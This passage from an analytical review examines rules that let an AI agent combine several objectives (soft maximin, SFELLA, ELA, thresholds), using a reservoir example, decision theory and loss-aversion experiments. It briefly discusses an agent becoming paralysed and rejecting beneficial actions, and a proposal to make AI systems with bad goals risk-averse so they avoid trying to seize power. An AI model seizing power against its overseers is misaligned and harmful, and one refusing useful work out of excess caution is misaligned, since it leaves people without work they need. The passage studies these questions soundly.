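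Smith and colleagues want their rule to handle many objectives, and the worst cases are most severe when there are many. Losses that large occur only when some objectives cost much more to improve than others. If all nine of the town's objectives cost the same to improve, all three rules would reach the same total.

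## Arguments from caution: unknown weights, risk and paralysis

The operator may want to avoid doing very badly on either power or flood protection, even though the two objectives are not owed fair treatment. Caution could justify this without relying on fairness or the psychology of losses, depending on what the operator is unsure about and which kind of bad result the operator wants to prevent.

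### Three meanings of "worst"

A plan can do badly on one objective, in one state of the world or at one moment. Suppose dry and wet years are equally likely, and the operator has two plans with these scores for power and flood protection:

| Plan | Dry year | Wet year | Lowest objective, averaged over years | Lowest total in any year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | 1 | 4 |
| X | (5, 5) | (0, 0) | 2.5 | 0 |

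An operator who wants to help the worst-performing objective picks X, because W's flood protection averages only 1. But if the aim is to limit the damage in the worst year, the operator picks W, because X achieves nothing in a wet year.

The result also depends on when the designer applies SFELLA. Suppose one schedule scores (4, 0) one week and (0, 4) the next, while another scores (1.5, 1.5) every week. Over two weeks, the first totals (4, 4) and the second (3, 3). If the designer applies SFELLA to these totals, the first schedule wins by 3.2 to 2.8, but if the designer applies it to each week's scores and adds the results, the second wins by 3.7 to 3.2. In the second case, the agent keeps the objectives level each week but does worse on both over the two weeks.

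Most of the theory of cautious choice is about the worst state of the world, so applying it to this principle, which is about the worst objective, requires a further argument.

### Wald's rule and a compromise

Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, studied a statistician who must act without knowing which probability distribution produces the data. His minimax rule makes the highest expected loss as low as possible, which is maximin with losses in place of scores. Wald thought the rule generally reasonable when the statistician has no prior probabilities for the distributions. He also showed that, under weak conditions, a minimax choice is best for someone who holds the least favourable prior probabilities.

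The original reservoir table illustrates this if its two columns stand for a dry year and a wet year. P scores 9 in a dry year and −2 in a wet year, Q scores 6 and 0.4, and R scores 0.5 in both. Wald's rule picks R. Someone who maximized the expected score would pick R only if they were at least 98 per cent sure of a wet year.

Wald also discussed limiting one type of error, which he thought might be desirable when errors differ completely in kind, as when one causes deaths and another loses money. The thresholded rule TLO-A treats safety similarly.

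Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, proposed a compromise between maximizing the average outcome and maximizing the worst-case outcome. The decision-maker first finds the best worst-case outcome that any option offers and keeps every option whose worst case is within a chosen distance of it. They then pick the remaining option with the best average, using probabilities guessed from past experience.

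In the reservoir example, R has the best guarantee, 0.5, while Q guarantees 0.4 and P guarantees −2. If the operator guesses that both kinds of year are equally likely, they choose R when the tolerance is below 0.1, Q when it is at least 0.1 but below 2.5, and P when it is 2.5 or more.

The tolerance is the amount of guaranteed performance the operator will give up for a better average. Unlike TLO-A's threshold, it is set relative to what the available plans can achieve, so the operator doesn't need to know in advance which level is attainable. But as with a threshold, a small change can abruptly switch the choice, as when lowering the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.09 replaces Q with R.

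### A derivation from unknown weights

The strongest argument for the principle is that unknown weights on objectives can be treated like unknown probabilities of states. Both are non-negative numbers that add up to one and multiply the scores. An operator who doesn't know the right weights can therefore guard against the worst weights, just as Wald's statistician guards against the worst distribution.

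Kurata and Nakamura's rule for groups of people guards against the worst weights in the same way. Imagine an adversary who picks the weights that make each plan's weighted sum as low as possible. The rule that results depends on the adversary's freedom:

- If the adversary can pick any weights, the operator is following maximin.
- If each of the n weights must be at least e, the adversary gives every objective e and puts the remaining 1 − ne on the lowest. The plan's value is e × (sum of scores) + (1 − ne) × (lowest score).
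- If the adversary can pick any weights but must pay for departing from equal ones, the payment raises the plan's value and discourages extreme choices. Suppose the payment is the relative entropy, the sum of w × ln(nw) over all the weights w, divided by a positive number b. The plan's value is then the soft minimum plus ln(n)/b.

Relative entropy measures how far the weights are from equal, ranging from zero when they are equal to ln(n) when one objective has all the weight. The adversary's best response gives each objective a weight proportional to exp(−bx), where x is that objective's score. These weights match the shares under the soft minimum, so with b = 1 this form of caution ranks plans in the same order as MORE and ELA.

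| Adversary's freedom | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, equal weights | 3.5 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Weights of at least 0.1 | −0.9 | 0.96 | 0.5 |
| Any weights, with a payment (b = 1) | −1.31 | 1.09 | 0.5 |
| Any weights, no payment | −2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

For P, the second row is 0.1 × 7 + 0.8 × (−2). Q wins whenever the minimum weight is between about 0.02 and 0.44. Wierzbicki and colleagues reached the same rule by adding a fraction k of the total to the lowest score, with k = e/(1 − ne), where e is the minimum weight and n is the number of objectives.

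The derivation lets the softness of the rule be read as a range of weights. An operator who does not know what k or b should be may still be able to say that neither objective deserves less than a tenth of the weight. A range is also a natural way to express the 2022 argument that nobody can determine an exact conversion rate between moral systems.

One objection is that the operator could average over the possible weights instead of guarding against the worst ones. If all weights are equally likely, the average weight on each objective is one half, and P ranks first. Wald's reasoning suggests the reply that the operator has no basis for calling all weights equally likely. This reply is more convincing for weights than for weather, because rainfall records can support a probability of a wet year, but there are no records from which to estimate the probability that flood protection deserves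 70 per cent of the weight.

A second objection concerns Korhonen's three products, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4.5, 4.5). Maximin picks the third, but no set of weights puts it first, so the buyer knows that it isn't the best one. Choosing it does limit the possible mistake, because it falls short of the best by at most 5.5 points, while each of the others can fall short by 10. That makes maximin reasonable for someone who will choose only once and can't learn the weights first, but a poor method for someone who could find out the weights by asking a few questions.

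The minimum weight also depends on the units, so the operator has to revise it when they change. If the operator measures flood protection in units ten times larger but keeps the minimum weight of 0.1, P wins with a score of 0.72 to Q's 0.64.

### Worst-case ratios

Thomas Weber's rule in *Relatively Robust Multicriteria Decisions* avoids this dependence on units by comparing ratios. For every possible set of weights, it divides a plan's weighted sum by the highest weighted sum that any plan achieves with those weights. The lowest of these ratios is the plan's value.

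There are infinitely many sets of weights, but Weber proves that checking each objective separately is enough. The lowest ratio always equals the smallest value, across the objectives, of the plan's score divided by the best available score. The scores must not be negative, so the operator first subtracts the worst available score on each objective.

For the reservoir, P achieves all of the available improvement in power but none in flood protection, so its value is 0. R does the reverse, so its value is also 0. Q achieves 65 per cent of the available improvement in power and 96 per cent in flood protection, so its value is 0.65. Whatever the right weights are, Q's weighted sum, measured from the worst available scores, is at least 65 per cent of the best attainable.

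Multiplying every score on one objective by ten leaves these ratios unchanged, but moving the zero point changes them. If the operator measures flood protection from −7 rather than −2, P's ratio on that objective rises to 0.67 and P overtakes Q. Weber allows such shifts because they don't affect which plan is best for any given set of weights, but they do affect how far behind the other plans appear to be.

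Choosing strictly by the lowest ratio can select an option that another option dominates. Weber therefore adds a small share of the average ratio, which makes the rule a soft maximin. In one of his examples, he calculates that giving the average a share of up to 8.6 per cent lowers the guarantee by no more than 5 percentage points, and a share of 8 per cent lowers it by about 0.01 points.

The method also produces weights under which every objective contributes equally. For Q, these are about 30 per cent on power and 70 per cent on flood protection. The operator can consider whether these weights are reasonable, which is much easier than judging the shape of a curve.

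### Caution across objectives and caution about chance

An agent can protect its worst objective and still gamble recklessly. When outcomes are uncertain, the designer has to decide whether to average before or after applying the aggregation rule. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning distinguish two criteria:

- Scalarised expected return: average each objective over the possible outcomes, then apply the rule to the averages.
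- Expected scalarised return: apply the rule to each possible outcome, then average the results.

The two criteria agree for a weighted sum but not for a nonlinear function such as SFELLA. Suppose an agent is offered a fair gamble between +5 and −5 on one objective. The first criterion applies SFELLA to the gamble's expected value of 0 and gives a score of 0, so the agent would be indifferent between the gamble and doing nothing. The second criterion averages the SFELLA scores of the two outcomes, 1.8 and −147.4, which gives about −73. An agent using it would accept a certain loss of 4.3 to avoid the gamble.

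A designer can't infer how cautious a rule is about chance from how it ranks guaranteed outcomes. ELA and the soft minimum with b = 1 rank those outcomes identically, but they can value gambles differently. With a single objective, the soft minimum equals the score, so it values the gamble at 0 under either criterion, while ELA values it at about −73 under the second.

With several objectives, averaging the outcomes before applying the rule can favor gambling. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that amounts to a choice between (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9). Its rule is a sum of logarithms, which ranks options in the same order as the product of their two values. A coin toss between the first and third options averages (5, 5), which has a product of 25. The middle option has a product of only 16, so an agent that averages first prefers the coin toss. But each toss ends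 in a lopsided result with a product of 9, so an agent that applies the rule to each outcome picks the middle option.

Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, describe a more extreme case in which the rule multiplies the scores. An agent that always achieves one objective or the other but never both can then be optimal under the first criterion and score zero under the second.

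The right criterion depends on whether good outcomes can make up for bad ones. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a patient with a commuter. Patients weighing a cure against side effects care about their own outcome, not the average over all patients, so the rule for combining objectives should apply to each outcome. A commuter who drives to work every day can reasonably judge the route by its average, even if an accident occasionally causes a long delay.

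The reservoir has both features. A month of low power sales is tolerable if other months make up for it, but ten safe years don't undo a flood that destroys a village. Kim and colleagues propose a framework that can handle such cases, in which the designer transforms the results of each possible outcome, averages them, and then combines the averages with another function. The operator could apply a steep penalty to each flood, leave power as an ordinary average, and use a soft maximin to balance the two. This separates the operator's attitude to chance from the priority given to the lowest objective, whereas SFELLA controls both with a single curve.

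### Why these criteria are hard to optimize

Nonlinear rules pose a problem for learning agents because the best action can depend on what the agent has already achieved. Peng and colleagues give the example of an agent that multiplies its scores on two objectives and can finish its task by gaining either (1, 1) or (10, 0). If the agent counts only future gains, the first option is better, with a product of 1 rather than 0. But if it has already collected (0, 10), the totals are (1, 11) and (10, 10), and the second option is better, with a product of 100 rather than 11.

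Their algorithm therefore tracks the accumulated rewards and the time remaining as well as the current situation. It rounds the accumulated rewards to a grid to limit the number of cases, and they prove that the result is close to optimal for smooth rules and a fixed number of objectives. The grid is a problem when there are many objectives, as Smith and colleagues want. With 100 levels per objective, two objectives need 10,000 grid points and ten need 100 billion billion.

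Averaging first causes a different problem, because the right action in one situation can then depend on what the agent would have received in situations that never arose, which also contribute to the average. Ding and colleagues explain that Q-learning, which chooses actions from information about the current situation, can therefore miss the best policy. A newer method that uses the whole history usually finds it in small test problems, but the memory it needs grows exponentially with the number of states.

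In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate prove that combining the objectives into one reward at each step and training the agent in the ordinary way generally can't reproduce maximin's ranking of policies, unless the same objective is lowest under every policy. Their general result is that a single standard reward, which depends only on the current state and action, can express a ranking of this kind only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of the objectives. A designer who already knew the best policy could often write a reward that makes it optimal, but that reward needn't rank the other policies correctly. Applying SFELLA to each step's rewards produces a standard reward, but it also produces the mistake in the weekly schedules, where the agent does worse on both objectives.

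An agent with only one objective can also be risk-averse. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to value resources according to the curve 1 − exp(−αw), where w is wealth and α is a positive number. This is ELA with a scale factor. The aim is for a system with bad goals to prefer modest, reliable payment to a risky attempt to seize power.

With α = 0.01 per dollar, such a system would prefer a 51 per cent chance of about $394 to a 50 per cent chance of unlimited wealth. Forethought also warns against too much caution, because a system with a much larger α would rather steal $10 with 99 per cent certainty than cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394. The system's behaviour depends on the curve's scale, just as ELA's choice of P, Q or R depends on the scale of the scores. The proposal supports using a curve for gambles over one quantity, but it gives no reason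 to help the lowest of several objectives.

### Limits on tail risk

Firms often guard against chance losses by setting a limit on tail risk. A common measure is conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. Like the soft minimum, it lies between an average and a strict worst case. Widening that share to all cases gives the ordinary average, and narrowing it brings the measure closer to the single worst outcome.

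*Conditional Value-at-Risk Constraint and Loss Aversion Utility Functions* illustrates the link between limits on tail risk and loss-averse utility curves with an investor who divides money between a safe asset that will be worth €1,030 and a French stock index with an expected value of €1,144 and a standard deviation of €249. The investor maximizes expected value subject to a limit on tail risk. This is equivalent to using a utility curve with a kink, where the slope below the kink represents loss aversion.

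When the limit applies to the worst 5 per cent of cases, the slope is 6.6 times as steep below the kink as above it. For the worst 1 per cent, the factor is 22. Both are far above Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of 2.25 for people. Changing how strict the limit was moved the kink but left these factors the same. In one case the kink was at about €840, well below the €1,030 the investor could have had for certain.

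The resemblance to loss aversion is therefore mostly in the shape of the curve. In loss aversion, the kink is at a reference point such as the status quo, whereas here it is where the worst cases begin. A regulator can limit tail risk without believing anything about how people feel about losses, and evidence about those feelings wouldn't show where to set the limit.

The same idea can apply to objectives. An agent with 50 objectives could maximize the average of its five lowest scores, rather than the average of the worst 5 per cent of outcomes. This rule results if the adversary can put no more than a fifth of the weight on any one objective. It protects the objectives that are doing badly without letting a single one determine the whole value.

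### The works cited for conservatism

Smith and colleagues cite three works to support the word "conservatism." Only one is closely relevant to combining objectives, and only under a particular interpretation.

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent follows the policy that does best in the worst of its plausible models of the world. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to cause a kind of event that has never happened before, even one its designers didn't think to list. The agent sometimes hands control to a mentor because pessimism discourages it from exploring. Its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability of handing over control falls towards zero.

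This agent has one reward, but its models can differ on what earns it. Suppose one model predicts reward for power and another predicts reward for flood protection. Guarding against the worst model then means maximizing the lower of the two scores, which is maximin over objectives. The two are equivalent only if the objectives are competing guesses about a single true aim. That condition fits Smith and colleagues' 2021 reasoning, in which each moral system had some chance of being correct, but not their 2022 view that every system has some value, under which both objectives matter at once and neither could turn out to be irrelevant.

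Turner and colleagues' method, attainable utility preservation, compares each action with doing nothing, as Smith and colleagues' rule does. But its penalty is a plain sum of changes in the agent's ability to achieve other goals, so it penalizes changing ten abilities by 0.1 each as much as changing one ability by 1. The method supports caution about side effects, but not a soft maximin.

The third work is *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs*, a 2020 post by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. It concerns how to build caution into AI systems whose learning resembles that of the neocortex, the outer part of the mammalian brain. Solving that problem wouldn't determine how much weight such a system should give its lowest objective.

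### Vetoes and paralysis

Caution about every objective becomes more restrictive as the number of objectives grows. Suppose an agent has 50 objectives and each action has an independent 5 per cent chance of harming each one. The probability that an action harms none of them is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8 per cent. About 92 per cent of actions therefore harm at least one objective, compared with about 10 per cent when there are two objectives.

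A wider choice of actions makes it more likely that at least one harms nothing. With 20 independent actions, the chance is 80 per cent, but it falls to 11 per cent if there are 100 objectives. The calculation also assumes that harms to different objectives are independent. If they always occurred together, only 5 per cent of actions would harm anything, however many objectives there were.

When every action harms something, a maximin agent prefers to do nothing. Smith and colleagues call this decision paralysis, and they suspect that something similar stopped a thresholded agent in one of their tests. A soft rule is less vulnerable because it tolerates small harms. Under SFELLA, gains of 1 on 49 objectives can make up for a loss of 3.5 on the fiftieth but not a loss of 3.6, even though the plain sum would still be above 45.

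An objective that can block almost anything in this way is called a "negative utility monster". The name reverses the philosopher Robert Nozick's utility monster, an imaginary being that enjoys resources so much that maximizing a plain sum of utilities would give it everything. A concave curve solves Nozick's problem by limiting how much large gains count, but it creates the reverse problem because it also magnifies large losses. Each added objective is another chance for such a loss.

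Paralysis can occur even without an extreme loss. Suppose an action's effects on many objectives follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. With enough objectives, an ELA agent approves the action only if the average effect is a gain of more than 0.5. If the standard deviation is 2, the average gain must be more than 2. SFELLA's thresholds are lower because it gives more credit for gains. An ELA agent would reject many actions that help most objectives and do considerable good overall, because their effects vary across objectives.

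The choice of zero point can make this worse. Suppose doing nothing lets power fall to −4 and leaves flood protection at 0, while the only repair would leave power at −1 and flood protection at −1.2. Measured against doing nothing, the repair gains 3 on power and loses 1.2 on flood protection. SFELLA scores this −0.9, so the agent does nothing. Measured from today's conditions, the repair scores −4.0 and doing nothing scores −53.6, so the agent carries out the repair. An agent that uses inaction as the zero point ignores the fact that power is about to become the objective in trouble. Smith and colleagues' principle of a consistent zero point therefore conflicts with the main principle whenever inaction harms some objectives more than others.

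### Asking a mentor

Smith and colleagues propose that a paralysed agent ask a human for help. The agent compares its soft rule with a plain sum, and asks if the soft rule vetoes the plain sum's choice and no other plan is usable. If both rules lead to the same choice, the agent doesn't need to ask, even if that choice is to do nothing.

With P, Q and R all available, the agent chooses Q without asking. If P is the only alternative to doing nothing, the plain sum gives P a score of 7 and doing nothing a score of 0, but SFELLA gives P −4.1, so the agent asks. It also asks in the repair example, which prevents the zero point from causing a silent failure.

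This reply fits well with the derivation from unknown weights, because the mentor's answer provides information about those weights. A mentor who approves P must think that gaining 9 points of power outweighs losing 2 points of flood protection. In a weighted sum, flood protection must then have less than 9/11 of the total weight, or about 82 per cent. Refusing P implies a weight above that. Either answer rules out some of the weights the agent was guarding against, so later choices need less caution.

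The proposal works less well when there are many objectives. A soft rule and a plain sum give different answers for actions that help most objectives and harm a few, so the agent could end up asking about most of the useful actions available to it. Cohen and Hutter's agent asks less often as it learns, but an agent with a fixed curve has no such tendency unless the designer uses the answers to adjust its weights or scales. Smith and colleagues suggest that asking could lead to such adjustments, but they don't specify a procedure.

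Asking also takes time, and doing nothing in the meantime isn't always safe. If the water will reach the top of the dam tonight, an agent that waits until morning for an answer has in effect chosen to allow a flood.

A more serious weakness is that the agent asks only when its two rules disagree. At one hundredth of the original scale, ELA and the plain sum both pick P, so the agent would, without consulting anyone, leave the valley less safe than it is today. Asking can correct a rule that is too cautious, but not one that badly chosen units have made hardly cautious at all.

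Smith and colleagues acknowledge an alternative in which the agent treats conflicts between human values as uncertainty about which action people would prefer, rather than representing competing objectives separately. When that uncertainty is high enough, the agent asks. Such an agent could ask about P even when every formula for combining the scores recommends P. They leave open whether this approach can do without explicit objectives.

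## Experiments with people: losses, floors and averages

Smith and colleagues rely on the observations that people mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains, and that they care about whoever is worst off. Psychologists and economists have mostly tested these in separate experiments, and a person can have one attitude without the other. For example, someone who counts every loss double but otherwise just adds amounts up would give two strangers $9 and $1 rather than $4 each, because nobody loses anything and the total is larger. Someone who insists on $4 each may still be happy to bet $10 on a coin toss.

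### Measuring loss aversion

The usual measure of loss aversion is a coefficient, λ (lambda), which is how many times as much a loss counts as a gain of the same size. Experimenters often estimate it from a list of coin tosses. Each toss might offer a win of $6 on tails and a loss on heads that rises from $2 to $7 down the list. If a participant accepts a possible loss of $3 but refuses one of $4, then a gain of $6 makes up for a loss of between $3 and $4. Her λ therefore lies between 6/4 and 6/3, or 1.5 and 2.

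Researchers pick different points in that range. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, divide the gain by the smallest loss the person refused, which gives 1.5. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, average the two ends of the range, which would give 1.75 for the same answers. Both methods assume that value is proportional to money and that people give heads and tails equal weight. With the probability weights that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, either figure would fall by about 7 per cent.

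The best-known estimate of loss aversion, 2.25, comes from the same 1992 work. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, point out that it is the median for 25 graduate students who chose between lotteries with no real money at stake. Researchers in finance still use it in simulations.

### Losses on one attribute, gains on another

A bet on a coin toss involves only one objective, money. *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1991) comes closer to the reservoir operator's problem by extending the theory to options that differ in several respects and involve no chance. Its central assumption is that losses and disadvantages, measured from a reference point, affect preferences more than gains and advantages do. Changing the reference point can therefore reverse a person's choice between the same two options.

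In one of their experiments, participants imagined that a training job was ending and that they had to choose between two new ones. One offered limited contact with other people and a 20-minute commute, and the other was moderately sociable, with a 60-minute commute. Some participants read that their training job had been isolated, with a 10-minute commute, and about 70 per cent chose the job with the shorter commute. Others read that it had been very sociable, with an 80-minute commute, and only about a third chose the job with the shorter commute.

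This is good evidence that people judge gains and losses from a reference point when they combine different objectives, but it doesn't support helping the lowest objective. The people coming from the isolated job had plenty of free time and little company, and most of them protected the free time. Those coming from the sociable job mostly protected the company. In both groups, loss aversion led people to protect what was already going well rather than improve what was going badly. Loss aversion helps the lowest objective only when that objective would also fall below the reference point, as flood protection does under plan P.

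Shopping data show a similar pattern outside the laboratory. *Reference dependence, loss aversion and brand choice* applied the 1991 model to supermarket scanner records, comparing each brand's attributes with the shopper's reference point. The model predicted purchases better than a standard one without reference points, and its estimates showed significant loss aversion. A 2014 review by Nico Neumann and Ulf Böckenholt, which Brown and colleagues describe, combined 109 estimates from 33 studies of brand choice. The average λ was 1.49 in the basic analysis and 1.73 after the reviewers allowed for differences between the studies.

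### How large is the coefficient?

The largest review, by Brown and colleagues, covers 607 estimates from 150 articles. In the version published in 2024, the mean is 1.955, with a 95 per cent probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts*, found 1.31 from 19 estimates in 17 articles. According to Zeif and Yechiam, the lower end of the 2018 paper's interval is 1.1, and only six of the 19 estimates differ significantly from equal weighting of gains and losses.

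The reviews differ partly because they cover different studies. Brown and colleagues accepted any empirical paper that estimated the coefficient, including those using field experiments, surveys, stock prices and television game shows. Walasek and colleagues accepted only published experiments on gambles that mix gains with losses, and only if they could get the raw data. They then fitted one model, with the same curvature for gains and losses, to all the data instead of averaging figures from different models.

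Averaging ratios also pushes the result up. If one person gives losses twice the weight of gains and another does the opposite, their coefficients are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25 even though the two biases are equal and opposite. In Brown and colleagues' data, estimates that average across participants have a mean of 2.95, while estimates for the median participant have a mean of 1.83. Their statistical model gives imprecise estimates less influence, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

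Selective publication could also raise the average, if results without loss aversion go unpublished. Brown and colleagues found only weak signs of this. Unpublished papers reported coefficients about 0.27 lower than published ones, which would still put the average near 1.7, and the difference was not statistically significant.

According to Yechiam and Tarabeih, Yechiam and Zeif's 2025 reanalysis of Brown and colleagues' data found a mean of only 1.07, not significantly different from 1, for lotteries with gains and losses of equal size that did not appear in order. Yechiam is one of the main sceptics about loss aversion, so he is not a neutral judge, but the next experiments show that there is good reason to single out these lotteries.

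| Review | Evidence | Mean λ |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | 607 estimates of all kinds | 1.955 |
| Neumann and Böckenholt | 109 estimates from brand choice | 1.49 or 1.73 |
| Walasek and colleagues | 19 estimates from mixed gambles | 1.31 |
| Yechiam and Zeif | Equal-sized, unordered gambles from Brown and colleagues' data | 1.07 |

These differences can change which option scores higher for the reservoir. If the operator multiplies losses by λ and adds, P scores 9 − 2λ and Q scores 6.4, so Q wins only when λ is above 1.3. Q wins comfortably with Brown and colleagues' figure and by 0.02 points with Walasek and colleagues', but P wins with Yechiam and Zeif's. Loss aversion alone therefore gives unreliable support even for the choice it seemed to explain best.

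### The sceptics and the replies

David Gal and Derek Rucker argued in 2018 that much of the evidence for loss aversion has other explanations. They questioned whether loss aversion explains the endowment effect, in which people ask more to give up an object than they would pay to get it. In an experiment at Cornell University, students who had just received a mug wanted about twice as much for it as other students would pay. Undark's *Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion* (2021) recounts that Gal ran a version of the mug experiment as a graduate student in 2003 and got the usual result, but doubted that loss aversion explained it.

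People may simply prefer to leave things as they are. Gal asked participants to imagine owning a quarter minted in one city and being able to swap it for a quarter minted in another. Most kept the coin they had. Inertia can explain this more easily than loss aversion can, because swapping involves hardly any loss. Collins (2019) summarises the sceptical arguments in *The case against loss aversion* and concludes that risky bets may provide better evidence of loss aversion than experiments with mugs, but that the effect depends on conditions such as substantial stakes.

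How an experimenter presents a bet also affects whether people accept it. In 1992, Donald Redelmeier and Tversky found that 45 per cent of participants would play a gamble with an even chance of winning $2,000 or losing $500. When Eyal Ert and Ido Erev presented the same gamble in 2008 as a choice between it and $0 for certain, 78 per cent took it. Refusing is the natural default when people are asked only whether they would play, whereas the 2008 version listed it as one of two options. The studies used different participants, so wording may not account for the whole gap.

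Kellen Mrkva and colleagues answered the sceptics in a 2020 paper subtitled "Loss Aversion Has Moderators, But Reports of its Death are Greatly Exaggerated". In a very large sample, they found average loss aversion coefficients above 1 in every study, even for losses of €2 to €7, and most of the averages were above 2.25. People with a stronger endowment effect tended to be more averse to losses in hypothetical investments, which suggested a common cause.

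Zeif and Yechiam then tested whether the lists of bets had produced this result. In one of Mrkva and colleagues' tasks, the possible gain was always $100 and the possible losses were $10, $25, $50 and $100. No loss was larger than the gain, so the list could hardly detect someone who cared more about gains than losses. A person who was equally likely to refuse any number of the bets would get an average coefficient well above 3, although such answers contain no information about losses. The losses also increased steadily, which may have encouraged people to treat the list as a multiple-choice question and accept only the best bet.

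Their first study repeated the original tasks with 400 online participants. Only 22.8 per cent accepted an even chance of winning or losing $6, as loss aversion predicts. Showing the bets in random order rather than in order of increasing loss lowered the average loss-aversion coefficient from 1.59 to 1.32.

A second study, with 401 participants, also made the list symmetric, with losses of $4, $5, $6, $7 and $8 against a gain of $6. Now 50.7 per cent accepted the even bet, with a $6 loss. The average coefficient was 0.92, which is close to what this method gives for neutral people, though it may look like a preference for gains. Someone who accepts the even bet but refuses a loss of $7 scores 6/7, or 0.86, and someone who accepts a loss of $5 but refuses the even bet scores 1.

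Across five studies with symmetric lists and 2,001 participants, Zeif and Yechiam found no loss aversion for small amounts, a weak effect when losses averaged $40 (1.16) and a clearer one at $100 (1.54). The endowment effect appeared even where loss aversion did not, and the two were only weakly correlated. FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in an atlas of replications, classes the replication of Mrkva and colleagues' paper as mixed. That seems right, since their results replicated with their own list but not with a symmetric one.

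Loss aversion can also depend on the range of amounts. In 2015, Lukasz Walasek and Neil Stewart found loss aversion when possible gains went up to $40 and losses up to $20, but not when both went up to $20. Quentin André and Bart de Langhe objected that it was unsound to compare coefficients estimated from different gambles. Walasek and Stewart agreed, but replied that whether people accepted the gambles common to all conditions still depended on the range. In *Absolute and relative stability of loss aversion across contexts*, Kellen, Klauer and colleagues also describe studies in which loss aversion disappears or even reverses depending on the context.

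People also differ a great deal in their attitudes to losses. Jonathan Chapman and colleagues measured these attitudes in representative samples of the US population, about 3,000 people, and reported in 2024 that around half were loss-tolerant, many of them willing to accept bets with a negative expected value. Loss tolerance was much less common among students, which is hard to reconcile with Brown and colleagues' finding that estimates of loss aversion tend to be higher in the general population than among students, though the two studies measure loss aversion differently. Either way, a designer who gives everyone's agent a loss-aversion factor of 2 would impose it on many people who don't share it.

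### Could these results set the curve?

Smith and colleagues' curves fit one of the sceptics' findings better than prospect theory does. Zeif and Yechiam's loss-aversion coefficient grows with the amount at stake, as it does under ELA and SFELLA but not under prospect theory with equal curvature for gains and losses. Scaled to match their figure of 1.54 at $100, ELA gives about 1.2 at $40 and 1.03 at $6.

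The same curve implies absurd choices about larger sums. Someone who followed it would refuse any coin toss that risked more than about $130, however large the possible win. Under SFELLA, scaled the same way, they would need a possible win of about $5 billion to accept an even chance of losing $500. The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that, in general, a concave curve over wealth that explains people's caution about small bets implies ridiculous caution about large ones. So the experiments can't supply a scale for ELA or SFELLA that works for both everyday losses and serious ones.

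### Floors, minimums and totals

Experiments on dividing money ask more directly how much priority people give to the lowest share. Norman Frohlich, Joe Oppenheimer and Cheryl Eavey began an influential series in the 1980s, designed to test Rawls's prediction that people behind a veil of ignorance would choose to maximize the minimum. Groups of five students discussed four principles for distributing income:

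- make the lowest income as high as possible;
- make the average income as high as possible;
- make the average as high as possible, provided nobody falls below a set floor;
- make the average as high as possible, provided the gap between top and bottom stays within a set limit.

The group had to agree unanimously on a principle and, if that principle included a floor or a limit, on its amount. Each member then drew an income class at random and received real money according to the chosen principle. About four fifths of the groups across the experiments chose the highest average with a floor. Almost none chose the highest minimum, and a small minority chose the highest average without conditions.

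This is strong evidence against both strict maximin and a plain sum. But it supports a threshold more directly than a soft maximin, because people chose a level below which nobody should fall and then stopped giving the poorest any special priority. In the reservoir table, a floor of 0 on both objectives rules out P, and Q has the highest average of the plans left. Smith and colleagues worried that designers may not know where to set a threshold, but these groups agreed on a number after discussion. However, the experimenters didn't offer them a rule that gives gradually increasing weight to lower incomes, so we can't tell whether people would have rejected one.

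Gary Charness and Rabin tested a softer rule in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002), using 29 games with 467 participants in Barcelona and Berkeley. In their model, a person cares about her own payoff and also about

δ × (lowest payoff) + (1 − δ) × (sum of payoffs),

where δ is between 0 and 1. An early version of the paper called such preferences "quasi-maximin". The social part of the model is the rule that Wierzbicki and colleagues recommended for engineering decisions, the minimum plus a fraction k of the sum, with k equal to (1 − δ)/δ.

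Charness and Rabin's estimates come from two-person games. A participant who was better off than the other player gave the other's payoff a weight of about 0.42 and her own about 0.58. A participant who was worse off gave the other's payoff almost no weight. This pattern is consistent with people being partly selfish and caring about others mainly when the others have less.

Self-interest drops out when the person deciding has nothing to gain. In two of the games, about two dozen participants each chose payoffs for two other people while their own stayed the same:

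| Even option | Uneven option | What participants chose |
|---|---|---|
| (400, 400) | (750, 375) | slightly more than half chose the uneven option |
| (400, 400) | (1200, 0) | about four fifths chose the even option |

Someone who went with the majority both times would take 25 from the person with less if the other person gained 350, but wouldn't take 400 so that the other could gain 800. They therefore value one unit for the person with less at between 2 and 14 units for the other. In the reservoir table, Q is the best choice at any exchange rate between 1.25 and 55. If the operator treated power and flood protection as these participants treated two strangers, Q would clearly be the better choice, whereas the loss-aversion estimates left the choice between P and Q in doubt.

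The first majority was narrow, though, and Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel found a more even split in 2004. In one of their experiments, 68 participants each chose one of three distributions of money among three people. The person choosing always received the middle amount.

| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest person | 9.4 | 8.4 | 7.4 |
| Person choosing | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
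| Poorest person | 2.6 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Total | 18.4 | 18.0 | 17.6 |
| Participants choosing it | 27 | 16 | 25 |

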